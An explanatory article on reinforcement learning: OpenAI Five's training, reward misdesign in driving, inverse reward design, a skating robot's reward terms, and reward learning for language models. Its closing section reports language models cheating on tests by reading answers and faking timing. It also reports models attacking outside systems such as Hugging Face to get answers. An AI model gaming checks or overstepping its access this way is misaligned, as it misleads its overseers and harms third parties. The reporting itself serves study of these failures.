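The Divine Rapier is a valuable item that falls to the ground when its carrier dies, and heroes on either team can then pick it up. OpenAI added it to the original run in November 2018 and noticed no harm. In Rerun the item was present from the start, and the agents' rewards and skill fell as they began to use it. With the item banned, their skill kept rising.

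Berner and colleagues suspect that the cause was team spirit, the setting that determines how far heroes share their rewards. It had reached 1 in the original run before the Rapier was introduced, but Rerun began at 0.3. Suppose the hero holding the Rapier earns an extra 10 in a fight. With team spirit at 1, each of the five heroes receives the average, 2, whoever holds the item. With team spirit at 0.3, the holder receives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and each teammate receives 0.6, so a hero's reward depends heavily on who happens to pick up the item. The researchers propose that this extra variation kept the agents from learning a reliable value function, which they needed to tell which of their actions had helped.

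This explanation is a hypothesis. Full sharing removes the variation when the item passes between teammates, but not when an enemy picks it up. The original agent was also far more skilled by November than Rerun was at the start, which may have protected it regardless of team spirit. The team could have separated the two explanations by adding the Rapier to copies of one skilled agent, some with low team spirit and some with high.

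### Why a long-trained agent may stop improving

One possible reason for a plateau is *primacy bias*, a tendency to fit early experience too closely. It can arise when an agent trains on random samples from everything it has stored. If the agent stores one experience and trains on one sample per step, it will have used the $i$th experience about $\ln(T/i)$ times on average by step $T$. After a million steps, it will have used the thousandth experience about seven times on average, and the 500,000th less than once. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this imbalance can distort what the network learns for the rest of training.

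A network can also lose *plasticity*, the ability to keep learning. The survey lists three mechanisms, which need not occur together:

- Dead units. A common kind of unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise passes on zero. If the input becomes negative in every situation, the unit's output and gradient are both always zero, so its own weights stop learning.
- Growing weights. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but it changes a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.
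- Collapsing features. Many units come to carry nearly the same information, which leaves fewer distinct signals from which to learn something new.

According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, which makes it hard to test whether a network has the problem.

Nobody has established that either problem held back OpenAI Five. Its training used each piece of experience about once and then discarded it, so the imbalance in the example above did not build up. Its learning rate had also fallen to as little as a fiftieth of its starting value, which could slow learning even in a network with neither problem.

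Gradual change may help preserve plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks can keep their ability to learn if their tasks change slowly. When tasks changed abruptly, blending the old task into the new one, or mixing samples from the two, greatly reduced the loss of plasticity. OpenAI's annealing also mixed old and new conditions, but the team did this to protect the agent's strategy.

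An old task can also interfere with a new one in ways that a general decline in the network's ability to learn doesn't explain. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) used 24 simulated robot tasks, such as sweeping an object into a hole or pushing one past a wall, that agents could learn from scratch within three million steps. In 780 experiments, they trained an agent on one task, then on another, and compared its success on the second task with that of an agent trained only on the second.

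The effect depended on the pair of tasks. Agents that had learned the sweeping task failed completely at the pushing task, whether they trained with PPO (the algorithm used for OpenAI Five) or SAC, which learns from stored experience. The same agents then did much better on a third task, closing a window, which would be hard to explain if their networks had simply lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning. Some standard measures of plasticity indicated damage during the pushing task, but others did not. Four published remedies for plasticity loss still left success far below that of an agent trained from scratch. The effect was generally worse with PPO than with SAC.

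### Resets, copies and selective memory

Developers can compromise between continuing and restarting by resetting only part of the network. A common version gives the last layers new random weights but keeps the stored experience, so the agent can relearn without collecting its data again. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports benefits from such resets across a wide range of tasks. On a simulated running task where primacy bias was not a problem, the agent regained its earlier performance within a few thousand steps. This method suits agents that store a lot of experience. OpenAI Five kept only recent data, so after a reset it would have had to relearn mostly from new games.

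Performance still drops after each reset, which would be a problem for an agent already in use. *AltNet* describes an earlier method, Reset Deep Ensembles, that keeps several networks and resets one at a time. Researchers are still working on how to design resets, and *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) is about using them to counter policy collapse in agents that keep learning.

Ahn and colleagues reset everything, but first save the old skills by *distillation*, training one network to imitate another. A fresh network learns each new task by reinforcement learning. A separate network then learns to reproduce the first network's action probabilities, while also training on stored examples from earlier tasks. The table gives the average difference in success, in percentage points, between agents trained on a sequence of tasks and agents trained on each task from scratch.

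| Task sequence | Algorithm | Continuing with the same network | Reset and distil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | SAC | −10 | 0 |
| Easy | PPO | −38 | +3 |
| Hard | SAC | −50 | −4 |
| Hard | PPO | −62 | +3 |

Resetting removed nearly all of the harm from the earlier tasks. When the fresh network also received features from the network that stored the old skills, it struggled with the pushing task again, so in this case even access to the old knowledge was harmful. However, these were separate tasks with separate rewards. Adding an item to Dota 2 changes much less, and most of what the agent has learned still applies.

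Distillation can also move a policy into a different network for the same task. OpenAI did this in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), where restarting would have lost weeks or months of progress. The new network acted in the simulator and learned to match the old network's action probabilities and value estimates. This let the team change the number of layers or units freely, which surgery did not allow. But the method worked only if the set of actions stayed the same, so it could not by itself have given an agent control of buyback.

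Distillation may also preserve the neglect of a feature. Training usually measures the gap between a teacher's probabilities $p$ and a student's probabilities $q$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

If the teacher chooses between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10% while the student gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.37. If the teacher casts a spell in 0.1% of decisions and the student in 0.01%, the divergence is only 0.0014. Minimising the divergence therefore does little to make the student copy the teacher's rare attempts, and nothing to make it find uses for the spell that the teacher missed. The student needs further reinforcement learning to find those uses.

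In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) combined copying with further learning. They transferred an imperfect policy to a new agent that learns the values of actions. Existing methods for this failed, but theirs did better than training from scratch on Atari games, a simulated walking task and navigating balloons in the stratosphere. Reusing an old agent's policy can therefore help even if its network is not worth keeping.

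An agent can also keep all its knowledge and restart only its exploration. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) tested this with Q-learning agents that store their value estimates in a table. A new action enters the table with a value of zero. Unlike a zero weight on a new observation, which is harmless, this zero is an estimate that the action is worthless. An agent that expects a return of 65 from walking towards a goal will therefore try a new "jump" only when it acts at random, which a trained agent seldom does.

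MORPHIN raises the chance of a random action to 100% when a new action appears, then gradually lowers it. In a test on a nine-by-nine grid, a jump became available after 300 of 400 practice episodes. The MORPHIN agent learned a better route that used the jump, while an ordinary Q-learning agent kept to its old route. Acting at random does little harm on a small grid, but in Dota 2 the agent would lose the skilled play that makes many features useful.

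MORPHIN tries to detect unannounced changes by monitoring the reward for unusual shifts. In a simulation of traffic lights, it detected when traffic grew heavier but missed when traffic later became lighter, because the new rewards were within the range of earlier rewards. It would also miss a change like the unlocked door, which doesn't alter the rewards the agent receives.

Other researchers try to keep only the knowledge that is still correct. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* describes WorldCloner, an agent that learns explicit rules about its world, revises those that new observations contradict, and practises in a simulation based on the revised rules. When deadly lava became safe, it adapted faster than PPO.

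Maity, Modak and Toso (2026) analysed the same idea mathematically in *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*. For each action in each state, their algorithm reuses data from earlier periods, going back until the estimates no longer agree within their margins of error. It does this separately for the reward and for what happens next. If a corridor is blocked, the agent therefore discards its old data about that corridor but not about the rest of the building. If at most a small share $\epsilon$ of the environment's details changes each time, the agent needs to remember only about $1/\epsilon$ past periods, or 50 if the share is 2%.

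Their proof assumes that the agent keeps receiving data about every action in every state. An agent that has stopped trying an action breaks this assumption. With selective memory, the agent can identify which old estimates to discard, but it still needs some reason to try the action again.

### When each choice makes sense

Restarting is most attractive once the environment has stopped changing and the developers have the resources for a full run. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery if the final environment is available and well understood from the start. A restart, or at least a full reset of the network, is also worth trying if the new task differs greatly from the old one, as in the robot experiments.

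Restarting training is more likely to make an agent use a neglected feature when the feature requires little skill. If a beginner can benefit from the feature, a fresh agent may learn to use it before a competing habit forms. But a fresh delivery robot would give up on the stiff hatch just as the old one did, and a fresh OpenAI Five would again be too weak to fight Roshan. Developers then have to change the training as well, for example by making the first attempts easier or introducing the feature later.

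Continuing from a trained agent is better when changes arrive often, when a deadline is close, or when only a skilled agent can benefit from the feature. An agent that already recognises a dangerous attack has less to learn about a shield spell than a beginner, though it still has to try the spell. Developers can anneal in the change, introducing it gradually so that they can reverse it if the agent's skill falls.

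Developers who expect to continue training an agent can prepare by choosing a suitable exploration method from the start. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, agents whose exploration methods added randomness or sought varied experience learned the original task more slowly but adapted most efficiently after it changed. The advantage was smaller when the change made the task harder.

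Developers can also combine the two approaches by continuing from the trained agent while they are still changing the environment, then restarting once at the end. Training OpenAI Five and Rerun took about 920 petaflop/s-days in total, less than a third of the rough estimate for twenty restarts, and Rerun was the stronger agent. Before the final restart, developers should check whether the order in which they added features helped the old agent, since the Divine Rapier caused trouble only when it was there from the start.

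## Driving and robots: rewards that omit what matters

Training from scratch can remove a bad habit, but it can't fix a reward that omits something important, because the new agent will maximise the same incomplete reward. The kind of omission that loses points or annoys other players in a game can injure someone when the agent controls a car or a robot.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents. These included every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for closer study and asked their authors for missing details. They then applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, but failing any of the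 last four is only a warning.

| Check | Question | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of measuring the outcome? | Yes in 13 of 19, and arguably in two more |
| Order of preference | Does the reward rank two trips as people would? | Seven of nine ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | How much risk of a crash does the reward accept? | Far too much in the other two |
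| Learnable loopholes | Does the reward encourage a bad habit seen in trained agents? | One racing car always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count; penalties for collisions and for repair costs would overlap |
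| Trial and error | Did the designers tune the reward to improve their agents? | Yes, for all eight teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the reward, discount, step length or ending conditions? | Yes in nine of ten |

Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." The reward functions in many of the papers instead rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Eight of the ten papers chosen for closer study had such terms, and none of the eight kept them separate from the true reward or discussed a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping.

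The eight teams that described their process had all tuned a weighted sum by trial and error. How the other rewards were designed is unknown. This tuning may explain why the audit found no spectacular loopholes, since the designers would have noticed and patched them. It can also fit a reward to one algorithm, as Booth and colleagues later showed. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when designers tune a shaping reward that they keep separate from the true one, or when designers learn something about what they want from an agent's behaviour.

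### How many crashes a reward accepts

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven gave the car that crashed the higher return. One of those seven was for a racing game, where a crash hurts nobody.

Another was the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, which gives 1 for each metre of progress. By the audit's calculation, a car that drives 500 metres and then crashes has a return of 501, while a parked car has 0. The damage from the crash subtracts only 0.00002, as much as the car gains by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The reward still favours avoiding crashes during a trip, because finishing a one-kilometre trip returns 1,003. But when the safer choice is to wait or not to set out, the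 reward favours driving, because the progress given up would add far more to the return than the damage would subtract.

The two remaining rewards preferred parking to a certain crash, so the next check measured how much risk they would accept. Let $p$ be the probability that a trip succeeds, and suppose that every other trip ends in a crash halfway. The reward is indifferent between driving and parking when

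$$p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

where each $G$ is a return without discounting. One reward was for crossing a road junction. It gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing takes about four seconds and returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and a car that waits until the 20-second limit gets −1. Therefore

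$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} \approx 0.835$$

At this point the car crosses safely about five times for each crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving scores higher than parking even if the car crashes once every 110 metres.

A car that crashes about every kilometre still counts as acceptable under the other reward, which is for driving slowly through a crowd. This reward was the strictest of the nine, yet Knox and colleagues estimate that such a car would crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Their estimate implies that the drunk teenagers crash roughly once per 2,000 km. They assume that drink multiplies the risk by 37, so sober teenagers would crash roughly once per 75,000 km.

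These comparisons are rough, but not rough enough to plausibly account for a factor of 2,000. The human figures cover only crashes reported to the police, and a kilometre through a crowd is harder than an ordinary kilometre of road. Knox and colleagues also had to assume some speeds and route lengths, and most of the agents had trained with discounting.

The indifference point also doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. A skilled driver can avoid most collisions with almost no loss of progress, and will do so even if the penalty is small. The penalty's size matters when driving safely means making slower progress, such as when the car must wait a long time for a gap in traffic.

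To make the junction reward as strict as the drunk teenagers' record of one crash per 2,000 km, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 10 to about 180,000. That distance is equivalent to 100,000 crossings, and each successful crossing gains 1.8 over waiting. An agent trained from scratch with that penalty would probably learn not to move, much as Sophy pulled over when its collision penalties were very large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

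The designer still has to choose the true value. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a manoeuvre that adds a one-in-a-million risk of death should bring at least $11.60 in other benefits. Some outcomes are still hard to price. If the reward for progress is proportional to distance, a taxi that always abandons its passenger halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

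### What newer driving systems maximise

The audit covers research papers up to 2020, most of them about simulated cars. It doesn't measure the safety of cars on public roads, because a company can combine reinforcement learning with other training and independent checks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a system. Its driving model learns from rewards and penalties in simulation, helped by a second model, the Critic, which detects poor driving. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic evaluates safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort. A separate system in the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Faster progress can't make up for breaking one of those limits.

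Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. This is strong evidence about the whole system but not about its reward, and the company's two articles don't give the reward's terms or weights. Waymo also trains its models on human driving. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke describes models that first copy expert drivers and then learn from preferences, because an incomplete objective leads to undesirable behaviour.

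Academic researchers publish their rewards in more detail. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. The researchers rewarded it for reaching goals and keeping to its lane, and penalised collisions, traffic violations and harsh movements. They assigned each simulated driver random weights for these terms and gave the network those weights as input, so one network learned many driving styles. Gigaflow averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. People still have to choose the weights when they use the policy.

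In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained smaller networks in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy them. The car received a reward of 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and a penalty of up to $1+0.1v$ for hitting another vehicle, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. At 50 km/h the largest penalty is about 2.4, as much as the car earns from fewer than ten waypoints, or roughly 660 metres of driving. This reward is also very lenient by the audit's test.

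The car learned to run some red lights without a penalty. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and the penalty applied only when a car crossed that line, so the car could drive around it in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. Most of the others arose because CARLA has a stricter rule for cars already over the line when the light changes. The researchers suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red.

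The car also received the positions of stop lines, but its reward had no term for them, because Sisask and colleagues wanted it to stop only when it had to give way and their map didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. To see whether the car used the lines, they set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the one on the main road gave way, contrary to the rules. When they hid the stop lines, the result changed in only one encounter.

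This resembles the delivery robot's slow gear. The two cars can avoid a collision whichever goes first, so the reward gives them little reason to learn what the line means. Adding a reward term for yielding is hard because Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded.

Human examples can supply such conventions. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, combine a minimal reward for reaching the goal safely with 30 minutes of human driving. Using the human data during training makes the policy less likely to develop habits that would surprise people. The resulting cars coordinated well with recorded human drivers who were not in the training data.

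A minimal reward on its own leaves more of the agent's behaviour unspecified. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy with reward terms only for collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. The reward needed almost no tuning, but it omitted comfort and lane position. In difficult traffic, the policy scored about 60 out of 100 when the other cars used the same kind of policy and about 47 when they followed a simple set of rules.

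As in Pan and colleagues' experiments, wrong weights seem to do less harm than missing terms. In *Driving is a Game* (2025), changing the weights had only a minor effect on performance in a driving benchmark, while removing terms lowered it noticeably. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) reports that a reward for safety alone produced a car that rarely collided but made poor progress. Adding a progress term raised the overall score to 82.4, and adding comfort raised it to 85.3. However, some improvement was to be expected, because the overall score has the same components as the reward.

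Benchmarks also define good driving differently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. Running a red light can be an advantage on another benchmark, nuPlan, because its scoring ignores red lights and rewards progress. An agent trained with a reward that omits something important can therefore still score well on a benchmark that omits it too.

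Designers can also change how the terms combine. The reward in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors for things like lane position, speed and time to a possible collision. Most factors range from 0.1 to 1. A car with a collision factor of 0.1 gets at most a tenth of the reward for its progress, however well it does on the other factors. In a weighted sum, high scores on other terms could make up for the danger. But a product, like a sum, leaves out anything its designer didn't think to include.

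### Treating the written reward as evidence

Suppose a designer trains a robot to cross dirt and grass and doesn't consider lava. If the reward has no penalty for lava, a robot that takes the reward literally will drive straight through the lava. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environments. Those environments contained no lava, so the lack of a penalty is no evidence that lava is safe.

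They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in training. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote and $w$ a candidate for the weights that the designer really meant. Let $\tilde\phi$ list how much of each feature, such as squares of grass, the robot encounters on average in training when it follows $\tilde w$. Then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\bigr)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

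where $P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it sees the written reward and $\beta$ expresses how good it assumes the designer is at writing rewards. $Z(w)$ adds up the exponential term for every reward the designer could have written, so that the candidates can be compared fairly.

Say the training map offers two routes, one over six squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass, and every step costs 1. The designer writes a reward that sends the robot over the dirt. Perhaps the designer dislikes grass, at an extra cost of 1 per square, which would make the grass route worth −8 and the dirt route −6. Or perhaps the designer doesn't mind grass, and the grass route is worth −4. With $\beta = 1$ and one possible reward for each route, a designer who dislikes grass would choose the dirt reward with a probability of

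$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-8}} \approx 0.88$$

A designer who doesn't mind grass would choose it with a probability of 0.12. If the robot initially treated both possibilities as equally likely, it now assigns an 88% probability to the designer disliking grass. But neither route crosses lava, so every possible weight for lava is multiplied by zero, and the robot learns nothing about lava.

It must then act on that uncertainty. Suppose it thinks that a square of lava could equally well be worth −10, 0 or +10. A new map offers a route over three squares of dirt and one of lava, or a route over six squares of dirt. On average the lava route is worth −4 and the dirt route −6, so a robot that maximises the average still drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the path $\xi$ with the best worst case over a sample of likely weights:

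$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w}\ w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

The worst case for the lava route is −14, so the robot takes the dirt.

Computing $Z(w)$ exactly is impractical because the robot would have to plan a route for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of possible rewards, and the other treats the robot's training behaviour as expert demonstrations. They also had to choose a reference point for the worst case, since a reward of −6 is good or bad only relative to something else. The average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

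The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and in the test maps 5% of the squares were lava. In one test, the robot could identify lava, but its reward had been written without lava in mind. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but on the test maps one sensor gave lava the same reading as the target and the other gave it the same reading as grass. A robot that took its reward literally could mistake lava for the target or for grass, depending on which sensor the reward used. With inverse reward design, the robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

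In the harder tests, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square and no label for lava. When the designer's reward was a direct function of those numbers, the method again kept the robot away from lava much better than literal planning did. When the reward depended on a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse, because the classifier could mislabel lava as the target.

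The tests used small simulated maps, and no human designers took part. The researchers chose the written rewards themselves or drew them at random, so the tests don't show whether people's mistakes fit the model. The method also assumes that the written reward works well in training. In Tartu, the training simulator itself allowed the car to drive around the red-light line, and a robot using this method could take that detour as evidence of what the designer wanted.

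Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the new terrain were a pot of gold, its worst possible value would be just as low as that of lava. The same caution could keep a delivery robot off a newly built footpath permanently. More practice with the same beliefs would not change this, because the avoidance comes from how the robot plans. The researchers expect that the robot will need to ask the designer about unfamiliar things. By asking, it could learn that the footpath is safe before driving on it.

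### A skating robot with 22 reward terms

Even when designers know what they want a robot to do, they may need many reward terms to specify it. In *SKATER*, Gu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid robot with four unpowered wheels under each foot to skate. It moves by *swizzling*, repeatedly pushing its feet apart and drawing them together while both stay on the ground. The researchers supplied no recorded human motion and no timetable for the steps, so the reward had to define the gait.

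| Reward term | Weight | What it encourages or prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Staying up | 0.15 | Prevents falls |
| Matching the commanded velocity | 1.8 | Prevents standing still or going the wrong way |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | 1.2 | Prevents unwanted turns |
| Arms and waist away from their normal pose | −0.4 each | Limits flailing and twisting |
| Head away from its normal pose | −1.0 | Keeps the head steady |
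| Ankles rolled sideways | −0.2 | Keeps the feet upright |
| Tilted body | −2.0 | Prevents leaning |
| Body height different from 0.66 m | −2.0 | Prevents crouching or overstretching |
| Feet less than 0.2 m apart | −2.0 | Keeps the feet from colliding |
| Feet more than 0.5 m apart | −5.0 | Prevents the splits |
| Wheels slipping sideways | −0.1 | Makes the robot roll instead of scrape |
| At least two wheels of each foot on the ground | 0.2 | Discourages stepping |
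| Balance point well inside the area between the wheels | 0.5 | Prevents tipping |
| Left and right legs mirroring each other | 0.5 | Prevents shuffling |
| Contact by any part except the wheels | −1.0 | Prevents knocks and scrapes |
| Body rocking | −0.05 | Steadies the body |
| Joint speed | −0.001 | Limits fast movements |
| Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | Limits jerks |
| Change in action between steps | −0.05 | Smooths the commands |
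| Energy use | −0.00002 | Saves power |
| Joints beyond their limits | −5.0 | Protects the joints |

The terms have different units, as Sophy's did. Despite the weight of −5.0, placing the feet 10 cm too far apart reduces the reward by only 0.5 per step, less than a third of the maximum reward for matching the commanded velocity.

Gu and colleagues removed parts of the reward and trained again, with five random seeds for each version. They tested each policy in simulation on 18 combinations of speed and turning. The balance point in the table is the *zero moment point*, which must stay within the area between the supporting wheels for the robot to stay upright.

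| Reward | Attempts without a fall | Same, for the worst command | Main change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 95% | 65% | |
| Without symmetry | 99% | 93% | Shuffled unevenly and used 23% more energy |
| Without the balance reward | 87% | 26% | Lifted its feet as if stepping |
| Without the balance margin | 90% | 0% | Still skated, but fell every time on one command |
| Without limits on foot distance | 86% | 0% | Feet outside the limits 76% of the time, up from 4% |
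| Without the slip penalty | 91% | 33% | Slipped 13 times as much and used 47% more energy |

The robot fell less often without the symmetry term, so a designer who counted only falls would have removed it. Without the balance reward, the robot fell more often than with the full reward but used 28% less energy, and it followed the commanded forward speed more closely than any other version. Whether these versions are worse depends partly on how much the designer cares about a true swizzle. Several of the measurements closely match terms in the reward, so it isn't surprising that the full reward did best on them. The researchers tested only these removals, and some of the other terms may be unnecessary.

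Gu and colleagues trained the robot in simulation, varying the friction, its mass and its motor settings, and pushing it every five seconds. The real robot then completed all ten 10-metre runs on each of three surfaces (tile, rubber and gravel) and averaged about 3 metres per second in faster trials. It used 63% less mechanical energy on wheels than when it walked on flat feet, but the walking policy was trained with a different reward, so the saving may not come from the wheels alone.

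The real robot still drifted sideways on straight runs and was slow to change speed. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the wheels, which can neither steer nor brake. If they are right, raising the weight on velocity would not help much.

A robot trained in simulation needs both a simulator that closely matches the machine and a reward with no missing terms, because neither makes up for the lack of the other. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) removed each in turn for a legged robot that can stand on three legs while using the fourth. With motor calibration, the robot could balance on three legs for more than ten minutes, but without it the robot kept having to correct itself. When the researchers kept the calibration but removed the reward for a regular gait, the robot bounced repeatedly and fell whenever it tried to follow a diamond-shaped path.

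## Language models: exploited tests and tools left unused

The skating robot's designers could measure its speed and the distance between its feet, but nobody has a comparable list of measurements for a helpful answer. Developers of large language models, which read and write text, therefore take most of their rewards from a second network that has learned which answers people prefer and from automatic checks, such as tests that a program has to pass.

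A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy and each piece of text it produces is an action. The reward usually arrives once, after the whole answer, so it is as sparse as a reward for winning at Dota 2. But the model can already write sensible text before this training, so some of its first attempts earn a reward.

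### Rewards learned from human comparisons

To build a *reward model*, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

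Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the score. If the scores are 3 and 1, a person should prefer the first answer about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The language model then trains with $r$ as its reward.

With this method, developers don't have to list and weight the qualities of a good answer, as Sophy's designers did for driving. They still decide who compares the answers and which answers those people see, and the reward model learns people's quirks along with their judgement. Suppose people choose the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The fitted score then includes a bonus for confidence of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A language model that simply maximises the score will sound confident every time, although people chose the less confident answer 40% of the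 time.

Developers usually restrain this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model, $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus multiplies the odds of a confident answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A tone that the original model used in 1% of its answers would appear in about 37%.

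*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a reward model that OpenAI created to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so OpenAI's language models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of these models' output to train new models, which learned to do the same.

### Rewards from automatic checks

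For mathematics and programming, developers can often give the model a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct or its program passes every test, and 0 otherwise. They don't have to choose weights for different parts of the reward, and the answer's style, such as a confident tone, doesn't affect the score.

Tests cover only some of what a program should do. If the task is to find the $n$th prime number and the tests ask for the first, fifth and tenth, a program that only stores 2, 11 and 29 will pass. The designer has to choose tests that a wrong program is unlikely to pass and protect them from the model, which often works on the same computer that runs them.

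*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a test of OpenAI's model o3. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring program timed the calculation and compared the result with a known correct answer. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already calculated. It also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

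Ignorance could explain the behaviour of the boat in CoastRunners, which had no concept of a race, but it doesn't explain o3's. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, however, it consistently said that its exploits were what the user wanted.

### Cheating in evaluations

o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which consists of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, although the tasks may also have been harder and the software around the model was different. The model gets no reward for a high score in these evaluations. METR therefore treats the cheating as evidence of what had earned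 rewards in training.

A year later, METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model cheated so often that METR could not reliably measure its ability. METR normally estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

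More capable models do not always cheat more. Of three comparisons that Rogero describes, two found that they generally cheat more, each with one company's models as an exception, and the third found that they cheat less. Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement, since a model that behaves well on a standard task may cheat on a harder version.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test the company then built from the hardest problems in a computer-security benchmark. OpenAI planted an easier way to get the answers, which required attacking a system outside the task. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did, and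 it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of attempts.

A score of zero on one planted shortcut is limited evidence, as OpenAI acknowledges. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute where internet access appeared to be on by accident, Astra took malicious actions against outside systems in 60 of 499 attempts. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with both models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a smaller improvement than the planted shortcut result suggested.

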